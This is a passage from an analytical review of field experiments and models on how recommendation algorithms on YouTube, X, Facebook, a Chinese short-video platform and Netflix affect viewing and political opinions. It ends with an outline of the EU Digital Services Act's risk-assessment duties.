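The third experiment produced two exceptions. Conservatives given the slanted feed ended up 0.03 further right than those given the balanced feed, and moderates who started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further right. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The second experiment, on the same issue, found no such effects, but the third had a larger final sample (2,715 people against 1,679), and its participants came from a different survey panel. A small real effect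 on some people is therefore plausible.

The starting video often mattered more than the feed. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Liu and colleagues detected no such difference when recommendations were balanced. They take the effect of the starting video as evidence that their experiments could detect persuasion. The results may also mean that a slanted feed prolongs the first video's influence, but a significant result in only one condition doesn't establish that the two conditions differ.

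The feed also affected how long some moderates stayed. In the third experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted feed. In the gun-control experiment, those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. Watch time can therefore change by a fifth or more in a session even when opinions barely change.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole hypothesis that recommendations become more extreme over time. Its 1,032 participants watched a series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. They couldn't choose the videos, which made the test stronger but less realistic. Rising extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes in any group, though moderates moved modestly toward the side whose videos they watched.

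In the data behind these experiments, YouTube's own recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones, which doesn't fit the rabbit-hole pattern. However, the researchers collected recommendations that depended only on the current video, so they couldn't test what YouTube would recommend to someone with a long history of watching partisan videos.

### What a short session can rule out

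The results put a rough limit on the opinion models described earlier. Take the update that De Pasquale and colleagues use, in which an opinion moves a fraction α of the way toward each item. Count a conservative video as 1 and a liberal one as 0. For people who start with a conservative video and then click at random, the model predicts the following difference between the slanted and balanced feeds after four choices:

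| α | Predicted difference in opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

The α of 0.2 used in the earlier example is too high for conservatives in the gun-control experiment, because it predicts a shift larger than the upper limit of 0.04. An α of 0.1 is still possible. These limits on α are loose, because real videos are usually less extreme than 0 or 1 and would move people less for the same α.

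The experiment can reject fast drift but not slow drift. At an α of 0.01, the difference would be far too small to detect, since the first three experiments could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.02 to 0.04. But the same α would produce a difference of 0.16 after 100 videos if someone's viewing stayed 75% conservative instead of 50%.

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, says the team can "rule out modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term" but that extending this to the longer term might require assumptions about how quickly effects fade (Pavlak 2025, *Research Record*). The first two experiments included another survey about a week after the session, which could have shown whether any effect lasted or appeared late. The team didn't analyse it because there had been no substantial immediate effects, according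 to an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues 2023).

Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers behind an earlier YouTube study, who warned that "even low levels of algorithmic amplification can have damaging consequences" across so many users and over time. According to the article, YouTube has about 247 million regular American users. If its feed radicalized one in a thousand of them, that would be 247,000 people, but the same rate would give only about six people among the 6,044 in the final samples of the first three experiments.

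Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group, effects of months or years of exposure, or effects of YouTube's earlier algorithms. They argue that their results are still hard to reconcile with claims that YouTube radicalizes people en masse. This is fair if the claim is that a single session noticeably changes most viewers, but the results are much weaker evidence against a slow change.

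### Longer studies of YouTube users

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, altered recommendations on people's own accounts. They recruited 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for four weeks and analysed the 1,188 who were active enough. During weeks two and three, the extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes for one group of 430 people while their browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning one. YouTube counted these videos as part of the person's history.

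| Share that was news | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

During the two treatment weeks, this group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. A third group, which instead saw banners about the benefits of news, showed no significant change. The treatment had no detectable effect on polarization, the accuracy of people's beliefs or the other attitudes in the survey at the end of week three.

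This is stronger evidence that people can watch different things without changing their views than a 23-minute session provides. But the added videos were politically balanced, so the experiment doesn't test whether two weeks of one-sided recommendations would polarize people. Two weeks also adds only about 14 news videos, even for someone who uses YouTube every day.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly recommendations and viewing affect each other. A one-point rise in the share of news in recommendations led to a 0.16-point rise in the share of news watched, while the reverse effect was 0.02 points. They conclude that recommendations have the stronger influence. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The data contain about 52 recommendations for every video watched, so a person's daily share of news watched is much noisier than the share recommended, and noise in a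 predictor usually makes its estimated effect look smaller.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) followed people for a year but did not change their feeds. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views. They then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become much more extreme with that of 286 whose views had changed little.

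The language in the videos watched by the more extreme group scored 6.8% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance. But these scores fell during the year, by 31% for anger and 20% for grievance, while the other group's scores rose. If angry videos were steadily radicalizing people, we might expect the opposite trend, although the higher level at the start could have had a delayed effect. The reported p-values are too small, because the researchers drew thousands of videos from the same 52 people and treated the draws as independent.

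The viewing records don't include the recommendations that people ignored, so this study can't separate the algorithm from the user. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to a one-sided YouTube feed for weeks and measured their opinions. In a seven-week experiment on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer, 2026) found that the choice of feed shifted political opinions.

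## Switching the feed algorithm on and off: experiments on X and Facebook

Researchers have twice replaced the feeds of thousands of social media users for weeks and then asked about their political views. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, turning the ranking algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes. On X in 2023, turning it off also had no detectable effect, but turning it on moved opinions to the right. If a feed's influence depended only on what it currently shows, turning the algorithm on and turning it off should have opposite effects.

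### The 2020 election study

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* From late September to late December 2020, randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

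People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less than people with the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in affective polarization, positions on issues, political knowledge or turnout.

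In a blog post on the Meta experiments, Tom Cunningham (2023) puts the estimated effects on affective polarization below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. People answered the survey about six weeks into the experiments, on average. Affective polarization in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or roughly 0.03 a year, so the results rule out a six-week effect bigger than a year or two of that growth.

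Cunningham argues that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiment measured, because the experiment was short and didn't change the feeds of participants' friends and family. Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause of the rise in polarization, because the rise began decades before social media and, from 1996 to 2012, was largest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

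The design also misses any effect algorithms have on what people post, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a companion experiment that kept the algorithm but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. It reports no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization.

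### A control group that changed partway through

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment, but Guess and colleagues didn't report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a different Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in this period (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024).

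Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under the algorithm than under the chronological feed. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been 0.591/0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's share, or 22% lower. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large as reported. This estimate is rough because the two studies measure untrustworthiness differently and their periods overlap only partly, so the right correction could be larger or smaller.

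It is harder to judge how Meta's temporary safety changes to the algorithm affected the attitude results. Because the comparison group used the changed algorithm for part of the study, the experiment can't show what switching off the ordinary one would have done.

Critics also questioned how independent the research was. By agreement, Meta could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. According to Courthouse News, Wagner later told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had said publicly that it changed its algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed this widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

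### Both directions on X

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation because users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each person to one feed. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and completing a final survey, about seven weeks later on average. The analysis covers the 4,965 people who did so.

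About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithm before the study, so there were four groups. All figures except the group sizes are percentages or percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed off | Switched on | Difference (95% interval) | Stayed on | Switched off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | | 1,918 | 1,841 | |
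| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 | +0.9 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 | −0.8 |

The first outcome measures how far people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On all three, the group that stayed off the algorithm differs most from the others. Seven weeks on the algorithm brought new users to about the same level as people who had used it all along.

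An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by +0.02, and the published p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been a change of −0.12, which is far outside that interval.

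The asymmetry is statistically significant. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero, but they add up to 0.14, about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89% compliance among those who installed a browser extension. Adjusting for compliance made little difference to the results. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), but checking for possible bias from this difference did not change the conclusions.

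### Who moved

Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to test differences between these groups reliably. Only the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed can be used to estimate the effect of switching the algorithm on. If party affiliation was similar across feeds, about 650 of them were Republicans or independents.

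Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off detectably changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Gauthier's university, Costa concludes that opinions shifted without an increase in overt polarization.

That is true of hostility between the parties, but not necessarily of their opinions. If Republicans and independents moved right and Democrats didn't move, the two sides grew further apart on these issues. The measure of partisanship and hostility also covers only 3,337 people, 68% of them Democrats, so the finding of no effect comes mostly from the group whose opinions also didn't change.

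### What the algorithm changed in the feed

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0 point. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% of the feed, and posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, and the algorithm changed the balance by only about 2 percentage points. This change is too small to explain the result in the averaging models described earlier, where an opinion moves toward the content shown. If conservative posts count as +1, liberal posts as −1 and others as 0, the average stance of the feed rises by 0.02, and no opinion can move by more than that. If the standard deviation of opinions on this scale were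 0.5, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 0.06.

The loss of news is one possible explanation. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?* (2026) considers the loss particularly problematic because people on the algorithmic feed saw less content that journalists had checked. Gauthier and colleagues put more weight on the change in whom people chose to follow.

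The researchers collected follow lists from 2,387 participants, 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed. Among these 556, the measure of following conservative accounts rose from 8.0% to 11.7% when the algorithm was switched on, an increase of 3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0). The increase in following political activists came entirely from follows of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

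The new accounts also appeared in the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had left it off. The confidence interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 participants across all four groups ran the extension at that stage. A check of feeds from before the experiment found no such difference.

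### A model with a follow list

Two equations show how this could produce the asymmetry. Let F be the percentage of posts from conservative accounts in a user's chronological feed, which depends on whom the user follows. Let x be the user's opinion, scaled so that someone at 20 stays at 20 if their feed is 20% conservative. Each step is a week, and z is 1 when the algorithm is on and 0 when it is off.

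F(t+1) = F(t) + 0.3·z(t)·(25 − F(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2·(F(t) + 2·z(t) − x(t))

In the first equation, users with the algorithm on keep adding conservative accounts to their follow list until these accounts supply 25% of their chronological feed. With the algorithm off, the list doesn't change. In the second equation, opinion moves toward the current feed, which is 2 points more conservative when the algorithm is on.

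With 25 and 0.3, F rises from 15 to about 24 in seven weeks, roughly as in the experiment. The 2 is the change in balance calculated above, and the 0.2 is a guess.

| User | F | x |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological user at the start | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| The same user after 7 weeks on | 24.2 | 21.9 |
| The same user after 7 more weeks off | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| Long-term user of the algorithm | 25.0 | 27.0 |
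| The same long-term user after 7 weeks off | 25.0 | 25.4 |

Switching the algorithm on moves a user's opinion by 6.9 points, while switching it off moves a long-term user's opinion back by only 1.6. After the algorithm goes off, the first user's opinion keeps moving in the same direction because it hasn't yet fully adjusted to the accounts they now follow.

Without the first equation, and with F fixed at 15 for everyone, only taste changes. Seven weeks with the algorithm on then raises opinion by 1.6 points, and seven weeks with it off lowers a long-term user's opinion by the same amount. Anyone who relied on this model and found that switching the algorithm off had no effect would conclude that it had no influence. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the 2020 study may have found no effect on attitudes because its users kept the friends, pages and groups they had picked up under the algorithm.

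### Rival explanations

A model with no follow list can also produce the asymmetry if opinions don't fade. In the DeepMind model, for example, a user's interest in a topic doesn't change after the feed stops showing that topic.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by restoring some users' old follow lists when it switches the algorithm off. In the two-equation model, when F returns to 15, a long-term user's opinion falls from 27 to 17.5 in seven weeks. If opinions persist regardless of the follow list, restoring it should make little difference.

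The X experiment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others, but it did not switch anyone on and then off again. Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that switching the algorithm on shifted opinions "but switching it off did not reverse them", but the second finding comes from different users than the first.

The asymmetry may arise because the two groups react differently. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Belén Laspra raises the same concern in her expert comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users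 towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

All four experts praised the study's quality but questioned how widely its results apply. The participants were active users in one country during one summer. The effects are probably smaller for occasional users, and nobody knows whether the effects grow or fade over years.

Walter Quattrociocchi adds that the algorithm may favour whatever content attracts engagement, which in this case happened to be more conservative, and that it could push opinions in another direction elsewhere. Comparing how often it promotes conservative and liberal posts with similar engagement would help test this.

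X's algorithm has also changed since 2023. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), a study of 715 US users published in August 2026 found that the algorithm favours posts that provoke anger, and more so for Democrats. This finding is about what people see, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm now changes Democrats' opinions.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

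Neither switch changed the combined measure, which included affective polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did change affective polarization by targeting specific content, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (published in *Science* in 2025). In summer 2024, they recruited 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension that reordered their "For you" feed on X.

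A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension reordered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

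| Experiment | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth toward the other party, out of 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each effect to about three years of change in the national trend. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long these effects lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but had disappeared by the final survey.

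The effect sizes are also puzzling, since a 23% increase in exposure changed warmth about as much as a 91% cut did. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the increase should have lowered warmth by only about 0.5 degrees. The interval includes that value, so the similarity may be due to chance.

This result fits the follow-list explanation. A chronological feed still shows posts from any hostile accounts a user follows, while this extension moved hostile posts down regardless of who wrote them. A platform could therefore have more effect by changing how it ranks hostile posts than by offering a chronological feed.

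Re-ranking had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This suggests that platforms could reduce hostility without losing much engagement, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The repost rate was 0.46% in the group shown fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group, and a fall of more than a third would matter to a platform if it were real.

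## When users' reactions retrain the algorithm: field evidence from a short-video platform and Netflix

When researchers change a feed, users react, and the recommender trains on those reactions. An effect can outlast the experiment even if the users haven't changed, because the algorithm keeps what it learned about them. On X, an effect may have persisted in a similar way through the accounts people had followed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a campaign telling people to stop watching and go to bed led them to watch more.

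### The sleep reminder

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user gets about 400 videos a day. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus to these clips' ranking scores for treated users, and dropped the bonus once one of the clips had appeared in the user's feed. Each treated user therefore got at most one boosted clip among roughly 3,200 videos over the eight days.

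Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from each group. About 18.5% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group and total use was 2.18% higher. Calculated by week instead of by day, the effects were:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
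| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | +0.4% |

The late-night effect was statistically clear in every week. The effect on total use was weaker, and after the campaign it was significant at the 5% level only in weeks three to five.

Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. That percentage is too high because they divide the increase by the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at those hours during the experiment. People who got a boosted clip were already using the app late at night, so their normal late-night use was higher than that average. Even so, the effect is large for one short clip.

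### Hidden demand in three periods

Luo and colleagues' explanation is "forced exploration". The campaign made the system show something it would normally have left out, and users' reactions revealed a demand it had missed. In their model, θ is the share of celebrity-related content that would suit a group of users best, and λ is the share in their feed. In its simplest version, viewing is

1 − (θ − λ)²

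so people watch most when the feed matches their taste, which never changes. The platform doesn't know θ and sets λ to its current estimate. It revises the estimate as data come in, but changes the feed only if the revision is large enough to justify the cost of an update. Luo and colleagues call the range of revisions that are too small the "inaction zone".

Suppose θ is 0.6, the platform's estimate is 0.2, and the platform ignores revisions of 0.1 or less. Ordinary data contain few reactions to celebrity content, so they close only a fifth of the gap. The estimate rises to 0.28, and the feed stays the same. The campaign temporarily raises λ to 0.3 and produces better data, which close half the gap. The estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the platform updates the feed.

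| Period | Share without campaign | Viewing | Share with campaign | Viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| During | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| After | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

In this model, users watch more because the feed suits them better, not because of the reminder's message, so their use can rise persistently without a change in their preferences.

The model matches the timing less well. In this example viewing is highest after the campaign, but on the real platform the late-night effect halved within a week. The model can produce a fall only if the boost brought the feed closer to users' tastes than the later update did, which is implausible for a single clip. However, the real system was also updating during the campaign week, so the first row of results may already include some learning.

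It is also unclear how much the system could have learned from the campaign. Data pooled across users improve everyone's recommendations, including the control group's, so the difference between the groups must come mainly from what the system learned about each treated person. The campaign supplied one extra reaction per person. That reaction could have changed the next few recommendations, leading to more reactions and further changes, but Luo and colleagues don't trace this sequence in individual users.

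### Did the algorithm learn, or did tastes change?

The clips may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment. To separate this from learning by the algorithm, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

Luo and colleagues attribute the number of videos recommended to the algorithm, and the share of those videos played, called the conversion rate, to the user. They scored 38 content categories by how often each had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the experiment. Categories with higher scores gained more recommendations. Conversion rates rose in nearly every category, but the size of the rise wasn't clearly related to the score. Luo and colleagues argue that advertising would have raised conversion mostly in celebrity-related categories, so the broad rise more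 likely came from better choices of videos within each category.

I don't think this separation holds. The recommender responds to what users do, so if the clips had given people a taste for games, they would have watched more games and the recommender would have shown them more. A change in taste would then show up in the part of the equation that Luo and colleagues assign to the algorithm. Conversion rates are just as ambiguous, because better selection and growing interest look the same in ordinary logs.

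Time of day could also explain some of the pattern. The platform's scores depend on the hour, and treated users were watching more at night, so their feeds may have contained more games and less news partly because night-time feeds do. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help check this.

Other results fit the hidden-demand account poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6% higher in the treatment group, or about 2.04% of the feed instead of 2.03%. Games' share was 3.9% higher. If the system had discovered an unmet demand for celebrities, we would expect celebrity content to gain more than games.

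Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's predictions about them would be the least certain. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

They concede they can't rule out a general increase in attachment to the platform. As evidence against it, they say that people didn't watch more live streams, which the campaign didn't affect directly. But the weekly estimate for live viewing has a 95% interval from about −2% to +3%, so live viewing could have risen by as much as total use did.

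The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign backfired but much weaker evidence of why. The platform could have identified the cause by excluding campaign-week data from training for a random half of the treated users. If the later rise in use had disappeared in that half, the algorithm's learning would have been the cause, whereas a rise that remained would have meant that the clips had changed the users themselves.

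### Why a small test can misstate a full launch

Platforms usually evaluate a new feed with an A/B test, which gives it to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. In the sleep-reminder experiment, 90% of users were outside the treatment group, and their behaviour supplied most of the data that trained the system. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, call the resulting error algorithm adaptation bias:

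bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

A new feed tested on a few users learns mostly from data that the old feed produced. Creators have little reason to adapt to the new feed, and the videos it promotes may not reach enough people to become popular.

A simple example shows how large the error can be. A new feed shows more untested videos, so each of its users watches one minute less a day. Their reactions help the platform find good videos for everyone, but the new feed makes better use of this information. If a share s of users have the new feed, people watch 60 + 4s minutes a day with the old feed and 59 + 6s with the new one.

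| Users with the new feed | Old feed | New feed | Measured effect | Average, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | – | – | 60.0 |
| 10% | 60.4 | 59.6 | −0.8 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 62.0 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| 90% | 63.6 | 64.4 | +0.8 | 64.3 |
| 100% | – | 65.0 | – | 65.0 |

Launching the new feed to all users would add five minutes, but a test on 10% of users shows a loss of 0.8 minutes, so the platform would probably abandon it. Most of the error arises because the new feed never gets the data it would have after a full launch. The rest arises because the old feed improves by using the new feed's data.

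Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, say the bias often favours the existing system. They report that a thumbnail redesign had no significant effect in two rounds of tests but a positive effect after each launch. They also report that changes to ranking formulas did better after launch than in tests. This evidence is only suggestive, because they give no figures for these cases and before-and-after comparisons can pick up unrelated changes.

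The bias can also favour the algorithm being tested. Suppose the platform in the example already uses the exploring feed and tests a return to the old one on 10% of users. The 90% row then applies, and dropping exploration seems to lose 0.8 minutes when the real loss would be five.

In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved that such tests can pick the worse algorithm. They consider a "greedy" algorithm, which always shows the item with the best average response so far and can get stuck on a mediocre item that had some early luck. When this algorithm runs alone, its total shortfall compared with always showing the best item keeps growing. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit, because the other algorithm does the exploring and takes the losses from it. The test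 then favours the greedy algorithm. But if the worse algorithm's fault is that it explores too much, the test ranks the two correctly.

Li and colleagues suggest that platforms track results across all users while expanding a test. If those results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, that version is probably the wrong choice. In the table, the old feed wins the 10% test, but average viewing across all users falls as more of them get it.

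Some field evidence suggests that data leak between groups in this way. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a large recommender that promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the change, those whose viewing overlapped more with viewing in the treated countries engaged more with recent content. This is a correlation, so shared trends could explain part of it.

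One remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data. In the example, with half the users in each group, this would give 62 minutes for the new feed and 60 for the old one. The test would pick the right feed but measure a difference of two minutes instead of five, because the new feed would learn from half as many people as it would after a launch. Brennan and colleagues also consider randomizing whole clusters of users with similar tastes, which works well only if there is little overlap in what the clusters watch.

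### A choice model for Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what Netflix viewers would do with other recommenders and checked the underlying model against an experiment. On each day, a user either watches one of about 7,000 titles or watches nothing on Netflix. The value of title j to a user is

v(j) = A·B(j) + bonus(j)

Here B(j) is a list of numbers describing the title, and A describes the user's current preferences, which a neural network calculates from their viewing history. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and depends on where on the page it appears. The probability of watching the title is

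e^v(j) / (1 + the sum of e^v over all titles)

The 1 represents watching nothing. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to 35 days of data from about two million US users in early 2025.

Netflix recommends titles to people who already tend to like them, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the bonus. The researchers assume that, among users and titles that are identical in the data the recommender uses, the remaining differences in what it shows are effectively random. This assumption is more plausible for Netflix than for most platforms because Netflix adds some random variation to its recommendations to learn about its users.

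### Checking the model against an experiment

For the check, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight treatment groups of about a million users each. In each group, it showed more titles from one category, such as films or scripted shows, and fewer from outside it. The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went. If the titles shown less often lose 100 viewings and one of the promoted titles gains 5, the "diversion ratio" to that title is 0.05.

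They fitted the model to the control group alone and used it to predict these ratios. The predictions correlated at 0.86 with the measured ratios and explained 73% of their variation. This is a much harder test than reproducing past viewing, and none of the opinion models described earlier has passed a comparable one.

The experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Replacing the entire recommender is a far larger change, so the following estimates rely on the model holding well outside the range of the check. They show how viewing would differ from its level under Netflix's current system:

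| Replacement | Chance of watching anything that day | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Concentration here is the sum of the squared viewing shares, so it is twice as high when viewing is split evenly among five titles as when it is split among ten. By this measure, the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations do. Matrix factorization concentrates viewing, as it did in Chaney and colleagues' simulations. A finding that one recommender narrows consumption may therefore not apply to a newer one.

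The estimated 4% loss could be too high or too low. The researchers used a basic version of matrix factorization without tuning it, and a better version might lose less. But the replacement would have learned from viewing that the current recommender helped produce, and it might do worse once it had to rely on data from its own recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues add that people might trust a worse recommender less, which would also increase the loss.

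### What personalization adds

People are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them than an average user would be without a recommendation, and the model also estimates why. For a typical recommended title, 51.3% of the difference comes from Netflix picking people who would be more likely to watch it anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on an average user, and the remaining 41.9% is how much larger that effect is for the people Netflix picks.

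The last figure depends partly on the formula, because the bonus for a recommended title is the same for everyone. Suppose there are no other titles and a recommendation triples e^v for a documentary. If e^v starts at 0.01 for an average user, the chance of watching rises from 1.0% to 2.9%, or about 2 percentage points. If it starts at 0.10 for a fan, the chance rises from 9.1% to 23.1%, or about 14 points. Fans may really respond this much more strongly, but the model assumes it instead of estimating a separate response for them.

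Moderately popular titles gain the most from this targeting. Very popular titles appeal to almost everyone anyway, and Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that the least popular titles may be too niche to target well.

None of these results measures a lasting change in taste. The model's A is only an estimate, so it can change even when a user's taste doesn't. The data cover only a few weeks, and the researchers avoid precise claims about whether users are better off. Netflix could test for a lasting change by returning all the groups to the same recommender, keeping the experiment's data out of its training, and comparing what the groups choose several months later.

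## A worked forecast of a feed change, and what European law asks platforms to forecast

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess certain risks before they launch important new features. The Act does not prescribe a method, so platforms could use the kind of model described in the earlier sections.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, in the final text published by the Council of the European Union, they must assess systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The article lists four groups of risk:

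- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

For the last three groups, the article covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so platforms have to consider harm that hasn't happened yet. They must weigh its severity and probability, and consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences it.

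Changes in users' preferences or opinions aren't on the list. They matter under Article 34 only if they contribute to one of the listed risks, for example by damaging civic discourse or someone's mental health.

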